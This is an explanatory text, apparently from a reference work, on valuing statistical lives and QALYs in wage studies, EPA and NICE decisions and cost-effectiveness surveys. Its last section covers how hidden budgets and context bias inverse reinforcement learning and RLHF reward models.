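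Across individuals, the researchers found that a 1 per cent higher wage was associated with a 1.77 per cent higher VSL. Earlier estimates of this income elasticity ranged from 0.4 to 1.7. An elasticity calculated from the two group averages alone would be close to 1, so 1.77 is a weak basis for predicting the VSL of people much poorer than the travellers studied. The African travellers were an elite. They earned about $62,000 a year on average, adjusted for local prices, and 77 per cent had a university degree.

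### Whether the poor should count for less

León and Miguel apply their estimate to a plan to build a new airport with road access for about $300 million. They calculate that it would prevent about 9.5 deaths a year. Valuing each death prevented at $577,000 gives a benefit of roughly $60 million over the life of the project, a fifth of the cost. With the American figure of $9.1 million, the benefit would be about $860 million, almost three times the cost.

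Sierra Leone's government has a budget, as Robert's hospital does, and $300 million spent on clean water or clinics would probably save many more people. The argument for using one figure everywhere is therefore weaker than it looks. A low VSL can be a useful warning that money is scarce and has better uses, but it misleads when someone takes it to mean that the people concerned matter less.

Thomas Schelling, who in 1968 proposed valuing safety by what people would pay for it, tried to prevent such misreadings. He wrote that he was asking what preventing death is worth, not what a human life is worth. He also noticed that people respond differently when they know who might die. The public will send money to a little girl who needs an operation, but few people will pay a tax to keep hospitals from getting slightly worse, even though more patients will die if they do. Robert faces the same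 problem in choosing between a liver for Johnny and other spending.

The philosopher John Broome objected in 1978 that this approach depends on not knowing who will die. Suppose a project will certainly kill one person in a town of 10,000, but nobody knows who. Each resident might accept $1,000 for the risk, so the project seems to cost $10 million. If someone then opened an envelope containing the victim's name, the victim would accept no sum of money. Broome argued that opening the envelope makes the project no better or worse, so the $10 million reflects only our ignorance of who will die. The VSL formula explains why the two answers differ. If money is no use to a person after death, the denominator shrinks towards zero as death becomes certain, and the compensation required grows without limit.

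Other economists replied that almost every road and hospital would fail Broome's test, since each will eventually kill someone whom a perfect forecaster could name. They also argued that people can reasonably decide about risks before they know the outcome, as the man saving for his child's doctor did. These replies answer the practical worry better than the moral one, because if the risk falls mostly on people who have little money and therefore accept little for bearing it, people are no longer equally uncertain about who will be harmed.

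American agencies avoid some of this by applying one average VSL to all Americans, whatever their income. Viscusi defends the wage-based average because it comes from trade-offs people make with their own lives and money, whereas the alternative is usually an official's opinion. He supports using it for everyone as a matter of fairness. Departing from a single value has also been politically difficult. In 2002 an alternative EPA analysis of an air pollution plan valued the lives of people over 70 at 37 per cent less than those of younger adults. Critics called this the "senior death discount", and the agency soon dropped it.

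The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2004 that using the same VSL for everyone can hurt poor people, even though it seems to respect them equally. Suppose a rule on drinking water would cost each household $100 a year and remove a 1 in 50,000 risk of death. At a VSL of $10 million, the benefit is $200 and the rule passes. A poor household with a VSL of $2 million would pay only $40 for the same reduction in risk. If the rule raises its water bill by $100, the household is $60 worse off, because it has to give up things it wanted more, such as food or heating. If taxpayers or the water company's owners pay instead, the household gains $40.

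Sunstein acknowledges that his argument depends on who pays. When poor people bear the whole cost, their low WTP is a good guide to whether they would want the rule, but a bad guide to how much they value their lives. When somebody else pays, a low VSL only makes poor people less likely to receive protection.

Another proposal is to weight each person's gains and losses by how much a dollar matters to them. With logarithmic utility, the weight is average income divided by the person's own income. If average income is $50,000, the two women with a gap of 200 have weights of 1 and 50, and both have a weighted VSL of $10 million. The weight cancels the bottom of the fraction and leaves the gap between living and dying. It also applies to costs, so the poor household still loses when it pays a $100 water bill for $40 of safety. Using a single national VSL amounts to weighting the benefits of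 safety but not the costs.

In 2023 the White House budget office told agencies that they could use such weights, but the Trump administration withdrew that guidance in 2025. Critics point out that weights can justify very wasteful policies. With a weight of 50, an agency could approve taking $49 from someone on $50,000 to give $1 to someone on $1,000. Like any correction for income, the weights depend on how quickly the marginal utility of money falls, which is hard to infer from people's choices.

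### The EPA stops putting a price on cleaner air

In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped giving a dollar value to the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles. It made the change in a rule on emissions from gas turbines, which power stations use to generate electricity. Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, notes that when the agency proposed the rule in 2024, it estimated that cutting the two pollutants would bring health benefits worth up to $670 million. The final analysis contains no such estimate.

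The agency gave uncertainty as its reason. In its economic analysis of the rule, EPA (2026) wrote that its earlier methods had given the public "a false sense of precision". It objected especially to using a national average benefit for every ton of pollution avoided, because the effect of a ton depends on the weather, air chemistry and how many people live nearby. It also questioned how much harm the pollutants do below the national standards. The agency said it would keep counting emissions and would return to dollar values once it was confident in its models.

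None of this concerns the distortions described in this reference. The agency briefly mentions the valuation of deaths and the growth of incomes among its uncertainties, but it does not argue that the VSL mismeasures how much people with little money or few job offers value their lives. That argument would not support the decision anyway, because if a lack of money makes some people's VSL too low as a measure of what life is worth to them, the remedy is a higher figure, a set of weights or a wider range.

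Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency has reported uncertainty for decades. Its software calculates a range of likely values for the number of deaths avoided and their monetary worth. They also point out that costs are uncertain, yet the agency devoted only six lines to this and kept its cost estimates. In the turbine analysis, the rule's net savings to industry range from $33.8 million to $87 million over eight years, at a 3 per cent discount rate. That range reflects different assumptions about how many turbines companies will build, but omits uncertainty about the cost of each one.

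A wide range of VSL estimates is often enough to decide whether to adopt a rule. If a rule costs $20 million and prevents 20 deaths, it is worth adopting at any VSL above $1 million, so a regulator doesn't need to know whether the right figure is $4 million or $10 million. If it prevents only three deaths, it costs about $6.7 million per death prevented, and the public can see that the decision depends on which figure is used.

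Some of the agency's critics share its doubts about the old estimates. Dudley (2026), in *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles*, finds it hard to believe that reducing this one pollutant provides half the benefits of all federal regulation, the share given in official tallies. She thinks the agency relied too heavily on cautious assumptions about risk, and she objects to using the same VSL for every age when many of those who die are elderly. But she concludes that the agency should improve its estimates rather than discard them.

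Her point about age is hard to settle. Wage studies cover people of working age, so applying their VSL to someone of 80 is a large extrapolation. Older people have fewer years to lose, which makes the top of the fraction smaller. They also have fewer years in which to spend their savings, which may make the bottom smaller too. So their VSL may fall much less than their life expectancy does.

The law professor Caroline Cecot argues in The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* that leaving out a large benefit while keeping the costs in dollars predictably makes protective rules look worse. This seems right, since a reader can't calculate a net benefit from a list of illnesses and a dollar cost. But she goes too far when she writes that mainstream economists have not seriously contested the method behind the VSL. Lavetti describes decades of dispute over the wage estimates,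 though most of it has been about how to improve them.

The agency denies that it is ignoring health. According to ABC News (2026), the agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, said it would still consider lives saved when setting limits. A spokesperson said that not monetising an effect is different from not valuing it. That is true in principle, since Robert values lives without putting a price on them. But he compares one way of saving lives with another, while the agency has to compare lives with the cost of equipment.

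The change applies to more than turbines. According to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), a supervisor told staff in December 2025 that political appointees planned to add wording about uncertain benefits to all new clean-air rules. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports that when the agency repealed tighter limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants in 2026, it again listed the illnesses that particles cause without estimating the number of cases.

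In March 2026 environmental groups and the oil and gas industry asked the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the turbine rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026). The environmental groups object to the emission limits as well as the missing health benefits, as one of them explains in NRDC's *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life*. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. In June it refused to let the agency abandon a stricter 2024 limit on fine particles, but that dispute was about the limit itself, not the value of a life, according to Daly's *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* (2026).

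Researchers outside the government have continued to make these estimates. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the repeal of greenhouse gas standards for cars and power plants, together with a planned weakening of other vehicle standards, would cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power plant repeal, the value of the lost health benefits was more than twice the savings the EPA had estimated.

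## Reading a value of life from public decisions

The wage studies and the study of trips across the Freetown estuary infer a VSL from individuals' choices about their own time and money. Governments and health services also trade lives against money. Like Robert, they have budgets and usually approve or refuse a programme as a whole, and an observer can search their records for a price per life.

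### Ten more miles an hour

In 1974 the US Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour to save fuel, with financial penalties for states that did not comply. An observer in 1980 could have learned little from a state's speed limit about how that state weighed time against lives. In 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 on rural interstate highways, and 40 did so at once.

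In *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) studied the 21 of these states with complete data. They estimated that the new limit raised speeds by about 2.5 miles an hour and death rates by roughly 35 per cent, so drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each extra death. At the average wage of $12.33 an hour, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of about a third of that.

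The change in the law mattered because drivers slow down when a road is dangerous. A companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), finds almost no connection between speeds and deaths in a simple comparison. That result implies that drivers gained no more than about $40,000 worth of time per death, so an observer who relied on it would conclude that they placed a very low value on life. The new limit changed speeds for a reason unrelated to weather or roadworks, which let the researchers measure the real trade-off between time and deaths.

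A state that knows its VSL and the value of the time saved per extra death raises its limit if the time saved is worth more than the VSL. The $1.54 million is an estimate of the value of that time, so it is an upper bound on the average VSL of the states that adopted the new limit. The bound doesn't apply to states that refused. Suppose three states could each save $1.5 million of time per extra death, and their VSLs are $0.5 million, $1.2 million and $3 million. The first two raise the limit, and their average VSL is $0.85 million, which is below the $1.5 million bound. The average for all three is about $1.57 million, which is above it.

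To estimate V*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone built a model that also includes the states that kept the old limit. If states differ in how much time they would save per death, and those with a low V tend to refuse the new limit, then the V above which states tend to adopt it is an estimate of V*. In a 2002 version of the paper, they report that the estimates were mostly below $1.54 million but "very imprecise".

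The reason may be that the state-by-state estimates of V were too imprecise to show with confidence which states had more to gain, which makes it hard to find the point at which states switch. The estimates ran from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, and chance could account for the whole spread. Only seven states with rural interstates had refused, and the researchers could not observe V for any of them.

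### Whose values a speed limit reveals

Even the upper bound is well below the $4 million to $10 million that Kniesner, Viscusi and their colleagues estimated from wages. Ashenfelter and Greenstone's reading assumes that lawmakers knew what a higher limit would do and acted on the preferences of a voter near the middle of the range.

In support of the first, they cite a widely circulated 1984 National Research Council report on how speed limits affect deaths. But lawmakers could have read it and still expected deaths to rise by less than 35 per cent. If they expected a 10 per cent rise, they thought they were gaining 437,500 hours per death, worth about $5.4 million, and their decision would show only that their VSL was below $5.4 million.

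Ashenfelter and Greenstone cite the fact that no state later reversed its decision as evidence that lawmakers followed the voters. But the median voter's VSL may differ from the average. If 51 per cent of a state's voters have a VSL of $1 million and 49 per cent have one of $5 million, a majority will want the higher limit, although the average VSL is almost $3 million. The other 49 per cent will then have to share the road with faster drivers.

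The states also could not choose a limit above 65 miles an hour in 1987. Congress repealed the national limit in 1995, and by the end of 1997, 27 states allowed higher speeds on rural interstates. Some of them had probably wanted a higher limit in 1987 and chosen 65 because it was the highest available.

### NICE's stated threshold and its decisions

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new treatments England's National Health Service (NHS) should provide. Unlike a state legislature, it publishes a price for health benefits, which it measures in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health or a longer period in worse health. Zeckhauser and Shepard (1976), in *Where Now for Saving Lives?*, proposed a way to weight years in worse health. If a patient would accept a risk of death of up to 20 per cent from an operation that would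 otherwise restore them to full health, a year in their present condition counts as 0.8 QALYs.

For two decades, NICE's stated range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. NICE normally approved effective treatments that cost less than this, while treatments that cost more needed an increasingly strong case on other grounds. Researchers have checked the stated range against NICE's actual decisions, as an observer would have to do with Robert.

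In *Does NICE have a cost effectiveness threshold and what other factors influence its decisions?*, Devlin and Parkin (2003) split NICE's guidance on 39 technologies into 51 yes-or-no decisions. No single cost per QALY separated the approvals from the refusals. NICE had refused one treatment costing little more than £1,000 per QALY and approved another at about £47,000. The chance of refusal still rose with cost, and the implied threshold was somewhat above the stated range.

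Devlin and Parkin also had trouble finding out what NICE's committees believed. The guidance on beta interferon, a drug for multiple sclerosis, gave costs from £35,000 to £339,000 per QALY, depending on how long the benefit lasts. The guidance on riluzole, a drug for motor neurone disease, gave a range that they could not find in any of the supporting reports.

Dakin, Devlin and colleagues (2014) studied many more decisions in *The influence of cost-effectiveness and other factors on NICE decisions*, and fitted what is in effect the noisy-choice model with two options, yes and no. Cost per QALY alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the decisions for which they had usable figures. In their most accurate model, a treatment had a 25 per cent chance of refusal at £27,000 per QALY, 50 per cent at £40,000 and 75 per cent at £52,000.

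Dakin and colleagues, whose study had funding from a group of drug companies, warn that factors they could not measure would push up their estimate that NICE valued a year of healthy life at £40,000. The estimate therefore does not show that NICE valued a year at more than it claimed. Suppose a committee has a limit of £30,000 but allows £45,000 for drugs that help dying patients. An observer who doesn't know which drugs were for dying patients will see approvals at £45,000 and overestimate the usual limit.

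The same caution applies to their results for particular diseases. The price at which NICE became more likely to refuse a treatment than approve it was about £20,000 for respiratory disease and £56,000 for diseases of the muscles and joints. If these prices reflected NICE's values, a healthy year would be worth almost three times as much to NICE for a patient with arthritis as for one with asthma. Dakin and colleagues say that the difference may instead come from which treatments NICE happened to examine.

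In April 2026 the range rose to £25,000–£35,000, though nobody had found that patients valued their health 25 per cent more than before. The government made the decision, and NICE (2025) said the new thresholds were meant to support the life sciences sector and the wider economy. Britain had also just reached a deal with the United States on drug tariffs, according to pharmaphorum's *UK pharma policy at a turning point*.

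NICE's committees seem to follow the threshold range they are given. Kievit, Ackermann and colleagues, in *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*, looked at 53 appraisals from the last year of the old range and found that committees justified their limits by referring to NICE's manual. The committees did not start accepting higher costs after the government announced the change. Bean, Monteil and Hewitt, in *How have NICE committees applied the new cost effectiveness thresholds*, compared 12 approvals under the new range with 13 under the old one and found that committees were using the whole of the new range. Both studies come from consultancies, and the second is very small, but their findings are consistent. Someone who infers a threshold from NICE's decisions today will mostly recover the range that a minister told NICE to use.

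### What the money would have bought

The right threshold for an organisation with a fixed budget is Robert's cut-off, 1/λ, the cost of the last bit of health it buys. NICE has said that its threshold is meant to represent this cost. Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015) tried to measure it without using NICE's decisions. They compared spending and death rates across the 152 local bodies that then ran most NHS services, one group of diseases at a time, and converted the differences into QALYs. Their best estimate was £12,936 per QALY, with an 89 per cent probability that the true figure was below £20,000.

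| Figure | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|
| NICE's stated range until March 2026 | £20,000 to £30,000 |
| NICE's stated range since April 2026 | £25,000 to £35,000 |
| Even chance of refusal, decisions to 2011 (Dakin and colleagues) | £40,000 |
| Health lost when the NHS spends less, 2008 (Claxton and colleagues) | £12,936 |

If the estimate is right, a drug that costs £10 million and is approved at £30,000 per QALY gives its patients 333 QALYs, while other patients lose 773. Claxton and colleagues give the real example of ranibizumab, an eye drug that would have cost up to £80 million a year at its original price. At £80 million, other patients would have lost 6,184 QALYs a year, partly through 411 extra deaths.

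About four-fifths of those 6,184 QALYs are losses in quality of life, which the researchers did not observe directly but estimated by assuming that spending improves patients' quality of life in proportion to its effect on deaths. *Critique of CHE Research Paper 81*, from the Office of Health Economics, which receives money from the drug industry, disputes this assumption. It also disputes the assumption that anyone whom the spending saves from death then has a healthy person's life expectancy. If these assumptions are too optimistic, NHS spending buys less health than the researchers thought, and the threshold should be higher. Claxton and colleagues accept that the assumption about survival lowers their estimate, but say that others, such as counting only one year's effects, probably raise it by more. Later estimates by a largely overlapping group, which *The cost-per-QALY threshold in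 England* collects, are between £5,000 and £15,000. None of these figures is in 2026 prices, so the size of the gap between them and the present range is uncertain, though there probably still is one.

Robert would never give up health at £13,000 per QALY to buy health at £30,000. An observer sees that exchange in the NHS's combined accounts, but neither NICE nor local managers make it. NICE approves new drugs, and the managers, who must fund what it recommends, decide what to cut. If the NHS were one person, the observer could reasonably infer that it cared more than twice as much about patients waiting for new drugs as about its existing patients.

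Local budgets affected the figure as Robert's did. Claxton and colleagues found that a change in spending had a larger effect on health in places short of money, so a QALY cost less there. An observer comparing two towns might conclude that the poorer one valued its patients less.

### When the NHS must cancel something whole

A threshold guarantees the most health for the money only if a health service can expand or shrink every programme by any amount. The economists Stephen Birch and Amiram Gafni have criticised thresholds on this ground for decades, and the subtitle of *The biggest bang for the buck or bigger bucks for the bang* calls them a "fallacy". In an invented example, a health service spends its whole budget on back-pain clinics and stroke units, and a company offers it a new drug.

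| Programme | Cost | QALYs | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | £10 million | 480 | £20,800 |
| Back-pain clinics | £6 million | 200 | £30,000 |
| Stroke units | £12 million | 600 | £20,000 |

If the service can shrink its programmes, it should close the clinics and a third of the stroke units. That frees £10 million and loses 400 QALYs, or one for every £25,000. The drug costs less than that per QALY, so a threshold of £25,000 gives the right answer, and patients gain 80 QALYs overall.

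Now suppose each programme is all-or-nothing. Closing the clinics wouldn't free enough money for the drug, so the service would have to close the stroke units, losing 600 QALYs to gain 480. The £2 million left over would make up the difference only if it bought QALYs for less than £16,700 each, which is better value than anything on the list. The service should refuse the drug. An observer who knew about the £25,000 threshold would see it turn down a drug that costs £20,800 per QALY and infer, as with the patients in Robert's option A, that it cared less about the people the drug would have helped.

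In a later paper, Birch and Gafni argue that the usual ratios treat a choice between whole treatments as a small change in the size of one treatment. They propose testing a new treatment against the choices decision-makers actually face, which here means comparing the drug with the stroke units. They also complain that a threshold doesn't identify which existing treatments to cut. If NICE approves every treatment that meets the threshold and nobody cuts any others, its guidance becomes, in a line Devlin and Parkin quote, "a prescription for continued expansion of the NHS".

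All-or-nothing options matter less when the budget is large. The NHS can usually absorb the cost of one drug through slightly longer waits and unfilled posts in many places, which is close to cutting services gradually. A single hospital choosing between a scanner and a ward can't spread the cost this way. Claxton and colleagues' method captures all-or-nothing cuts to some extent because it measures what happened to patients when budgets differed, but it gives an average, so it can't show what any one approval will displace.

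The complaint about what should be cut is harder to answer. In November 2026 the British drug industry's trade body estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher threshold (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Unless the NHS gets matching extra money, other patients will lose something, and those patients are much harder to count.

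### From $19,000 to $2.8 million for a year of life

*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected cost estimates for 587 American life-saving measures. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. If governments and hospitals all put the same value on life, we might expect them to pay similar amounts to save it.

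Tengs and colleagues gathered these figures from published analyses, which often cover measures that nobody adopted. Many of the figures therefore don't reflect what anyone chose to spend, so they can't prove that public priorities make no sense. If a regulator studies a rule that would cost $10 billion per life-year and rejects it, the figure is a price that the regulator refused to pay.

Tengs and John Graham later estimated how widely each of 185 measures was used, in work Tengs described for NCPA, an American think tank. Together, the measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved 1,230,000. This is much better evidence of waste because it takes account of what people did, but it doesn't show that anyone valued some lives less than others.

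Suppose a city's road department can save one more life for $2 million and its health department can save one for $200,000. If the mayor can move money between them, moving $2 million from roads to health would save ten people and lose one. A mayor who knows this and leaves the budgets alone is either making a mistake or wants something besides saving lives. But if the road budget comes from a fuel tax that the law reserves for roads, the mayor can't move it. Each department may then be doing as well as it can with its own budget, which has its own shadow price, and both may value life equally.

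The money in Tengs and colleagues' survey came from many sources. A chemical company pays to control its emissions, and an insurer or a hospital pays for a vaccine. If a regulator drops the emissions rule, the company keeps the money and no hospital receives it. Zeckhauser and Shepard therefore ask whose money should save which lives. Congress could in principle tax the company and fund the vaccine, so the charge of inconsistency is stronger against Congress than against the regulator or the hospital. But voters may accept a rule that makes polluters pay and reject a tax that raises the same amount.

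Zeckhauser and Shepard also argue that most disputes about saving lives come from different predictions. In their example, supporters and opponents of nuclear power disagreed more about how dangerous and expensive it would be than about what a life was worth. Costs per life-year also depend on predictions. If an agency spends $50 million on a rule that it expects to save 25 people, it expects to pay $2 million per life. If a later analyst finds that the rule saved one person, the recorded cost will be $50 million per life, which the agency never meant to pay.

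Sometimes a decision-maker knowingly accepts different prices within one budget. NICE applies a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY to treatments for very rare diseases, up to ten times its normal one, and the same NHS pays for both. NICE says this is because it is difficult to develop medicines and gather evidence when there are so few patients. If so, the higher price is an incentive for drug companies, and NICE can accept it without believing that a year of life is worth more to someone whose disease is rare.

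## What these distortions do to reward models

NICE's threshold and Robert's cut-off each describe how an organisation spends a particular budget. AI developers also infer values from choices, but they then build a system that acts on those values, often with more money or time than the people it learned from. A cut-off that suited those people's budgets can be badly wrong for the system.

### Two routes from behaviour to reward

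One route is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The learner needs a behavioural model, which is a rule for predicting behaviour from a reward function, and runs this rule backwards to infer a reward function from what someone did. A common choice is the noisy-choice model applied at every step. If s is the person's situation and a is an action, then

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = E\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

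Here R is the reward for taking action a and reaching situation s′, and V(s′) is the value of everything that follows. The discount factor γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now.

This model can account for a budget, because s can include how much money the person has left. The man's refusal of treatment for his knee then makes sense, since spending $60 would leave him unable to pay a doctor for his child. If the designer leaves money out of s, only R can explain his refusal, and the learner will conclude that he doesn't want the treatment.

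The other route is the usual way to train chatbots. People compare two answers to the same question, and developers train a reward model to predict which one they will choose. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the standard reward model uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

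$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

Reward model training uses the noisy-choice model with two options and β fixed at 1. It adjusts the scores r to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The score depends only on the question and the answer, so if the answer's cost, the person's budget or the time they had to read affected the choices, training builds that effect into r.

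### A system with more to spend than Robert

Suppose an engineer trains a purchasing system on Robert's accounts from years when he had $100 million, and the system learns the mistaken rule that a life is worth $500,000.

If the hospital gives this system $30 million, it buys exactly what Robert would, because the money runs out before the price matters. With $150 million, it refuses the transplants and keeps the rest, as Ruth did because she really put a price on a life. Thirty people whom Robert would have saved then die. Testing the system on Robert's old accounts would not have revealed the problem, because the system predicts those purchases correctly.

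Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish between using IRL to make a machine copy an expert and using it to learn the expert's goals. For copying, the inferred reward only has to help the machine imitate the expert, whereas learning the expert's goals requires a reward that matches them. In this example, copying Robert works while his budget stays the same, but a system that must act sensibly with a larger budget needs a reward that matches his goals.

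### How far a small mistake can go

Skalse and Abate asked how wrong an inferred reward function can be when the learner's model of behaviour is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, where both rank every possible way of behaving in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

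One error turns out to be harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the same researchers had proved that a learner using the noisy-choice model can assume the wrong β and still rank all behaviour correctly, because β only stretches or shrinks the rewards. Their later theorems are much less reassuring:

- If the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, however small the error, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.
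- The same is true if the learner is wrong about what any action leads to.
- If the person's behaviour differs slightly from what the behavioural model predicts, the learner can't guarantee any distance below 1.

The third theorem covers any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward. Someone who faintly likes coffee and someone who faintly dislikes it will both choose almost at random, so a tiny change in behaviour can make one look like the other. Skalse and Abate don't find this very worrying, since few people have such faint preferences about everything. But they prove that the problem remains even if the learner considers only reward functions of a fixed size.

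An appendix to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* explains the first theorem with a choice between a direct route and one with a stop on the way. In a version with invented numbers, a woman can either have a small treat today, worth 1 to her, or do a day's work, worth 0, and collect a prize worth 2 tomorrow. Her discount factor is 0.90, so working is worth 0.90 × 2, or 1.8. With β = 1, she works 69 per cent of the time.

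The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.89. It could fit her behaviour perfectly by assigning the work a value to her of 179.8 and the prize a value of −200, because 179.8 − 0.89 × 200 is also 1.8. If an engineer later corrects the discount factor to 0.90, the value of working becomes 179.8 − 0.90 × 200, or −0.2, and a system acting for her would take the treat. The system would also turn down the prize if somebody offered it to her without the work.

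No sensible learner would start with those numbers. The main limit of the theorems is that they concern the worst case, so one bad pair of reward functions can break a guarantee, however rarely a learner would choose it. A learner that minimised the sum of squared rewards would value the work at about 1.0 and the prize at 0.9. It would then predict her choice correctly with either discount factor, but would still wrongly infer that she enjoys the work, as in the 99-day plan. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the learner to plausible reward functions might avoid some of their results, but only if the true one is among them.

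The theorems involve no human data, so they can't show how large the errors are in practice. They do show that a behavioural model needs the most care in its assumptions about what actions lead to and in its discount factor, and budgets affect both. A learner that doesn't know about the sick child is wrong about what spending $60 leads to. The households in Bamako became more or less impatient from week to week depending on how much cash they had, which makes it hard to choose a single discount factor for them.

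### Short answers for one credit, long answers for five

Usage logs are a tempting source of preference data because companies already collect them. Suppose a chatbot service sells credits, and users choose between a short answer for 1 credit and a long answer for 5. If users choose the short answer 80 per cent of the time, a developer who fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the logs will score short answers ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, higher than long ones.

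But the users have to make their credits last. If each credit has a shadow price of λ, the logs reflect the value of each answer minus the value of the credits it uses up. Writing S for short and L for long,

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = (r_S - \lambda) - (r_L - 5\lambda) = r_S - r_L + 4\lambda$$

If λ is 0.5, then r_S − r_L is 1.39 − 2, or −0.61. The users in fact prefer long answers by 0.61, and they would choose them 65 per cent of the time if both kinds were free.

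| Shadow price of a credit | How much better users think long answers are | Choices of long answers if both were free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 | 20% |
| 0.2 | −0.59 | 36% |
| 0.35 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 65% |
| 1 | 2.61 | 93% |

Every row of the table fits the same logs. Collecting more choices at the same prices would not help the developer work out which row is right.

As long as the service keeps charging the same prices to similar users, the fitted scores predict their choices well. But if the developer uses the scores to train an assistant for a company whose staff can ask as much as they like, the assistant will give them short answers, even though most of them would choose long ones.

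The shadow price also varies between users. Suppose everyone prefers long answers by 0.61, but half of the users have unlimited plans and the other half have a shadow price of 0.5. The first half choose short answers 35 per cent of the time and the second half 80 per cent. Together they choose short answers about 58 per cent of the time, so the reward model still scores short answers higher, by 0.30, even though every user prefers long ones. A user with plenty of credits might also choose a short answer to save credits for a harder question.

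Free services have a version of this problem, because their users have limited time. Companies often record engagement, meaning how long people read, what they click on and whether they come back. This can understate what people value, since someone who reads only the first two lines of an answer on a crowded train may have wanted the rest. It can also overstate it. A bored person in a waiting room will seem to value everything they read. An answer that takes three messages to solve a problem also produces more engagement than one that solves it in a single message, although nearly everyone would prefer the single message if they thought about it.

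### Hidden context

A user's remaining credits are an example of hidden context, the term *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data the reward model receives. Other examples include the rater's identity, instructions and mood.

In their hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students about college. It asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income Americans pay for college. Most users are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20 per cent gain 10. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But people choose the answer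 without it in 80 per cent of comparisons, and the reward model scores that answer 1.39 higher.

The reward model receives the same 80–20 split as in the credits example, so it produces the same score. The users in that example wanted long answers but were short of credits. Here, most users prefer the winning answer, but the others lose far more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when some of the context behind comparisons is hidden, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. They also prove that no method can always recover each answer's average value from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

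The researchers used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In half of it, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers then checked how often the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters about helpfulness |
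|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness was safe but no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Mixing the two kinds of comparison produced an unintended compromise. The researchers then trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, and ranked answers by the bottom of the range. This lowered the jailbreak figure to 13.4 per cent, while agreement about helpfulness fell only slightly, to 66.2 per cent. They measured scores rather than the behaviour of a finished chatbot, and the hidden context was the raters' instructions, not their income.

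### What a choice between two answers leaves out

A rater has to choose between whole answers, as the holidaymaker had to choose between whole packages. If one answer has two more correct facts and the other is clearer, choosing the first shows only that the rater values the two facts at least as much as the extra clarity. The rater might prefer an answer with the facts of the first and the clarity of the second, but can't choose that.

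The choice also doesn't show how much the difference matters. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give an example of two chatbots answering three questions. The first chatbot avoids a dangerous medical error on one question, an improvement worth 100. The second does slightly better on the other two, which is worth 0.2 each time. The second chatbot wins two comparisons out of three, but the first is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only such comparisons can always find the best chatbot. Two people who agree about which answer is better on every question will make identical choices between answers, even if they disagree about which questions matter.

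The Bradley-Terry formula estimates how strongly people prefer an answer from how often they choose it, so an answer that wins 95 per cent of the time gets a much higher score than one that wins 60 per cent. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone will choose an answer without a spelling mistake, just as nearly everyone will choose one without dangerous medical advice, so both improvements look equally important.

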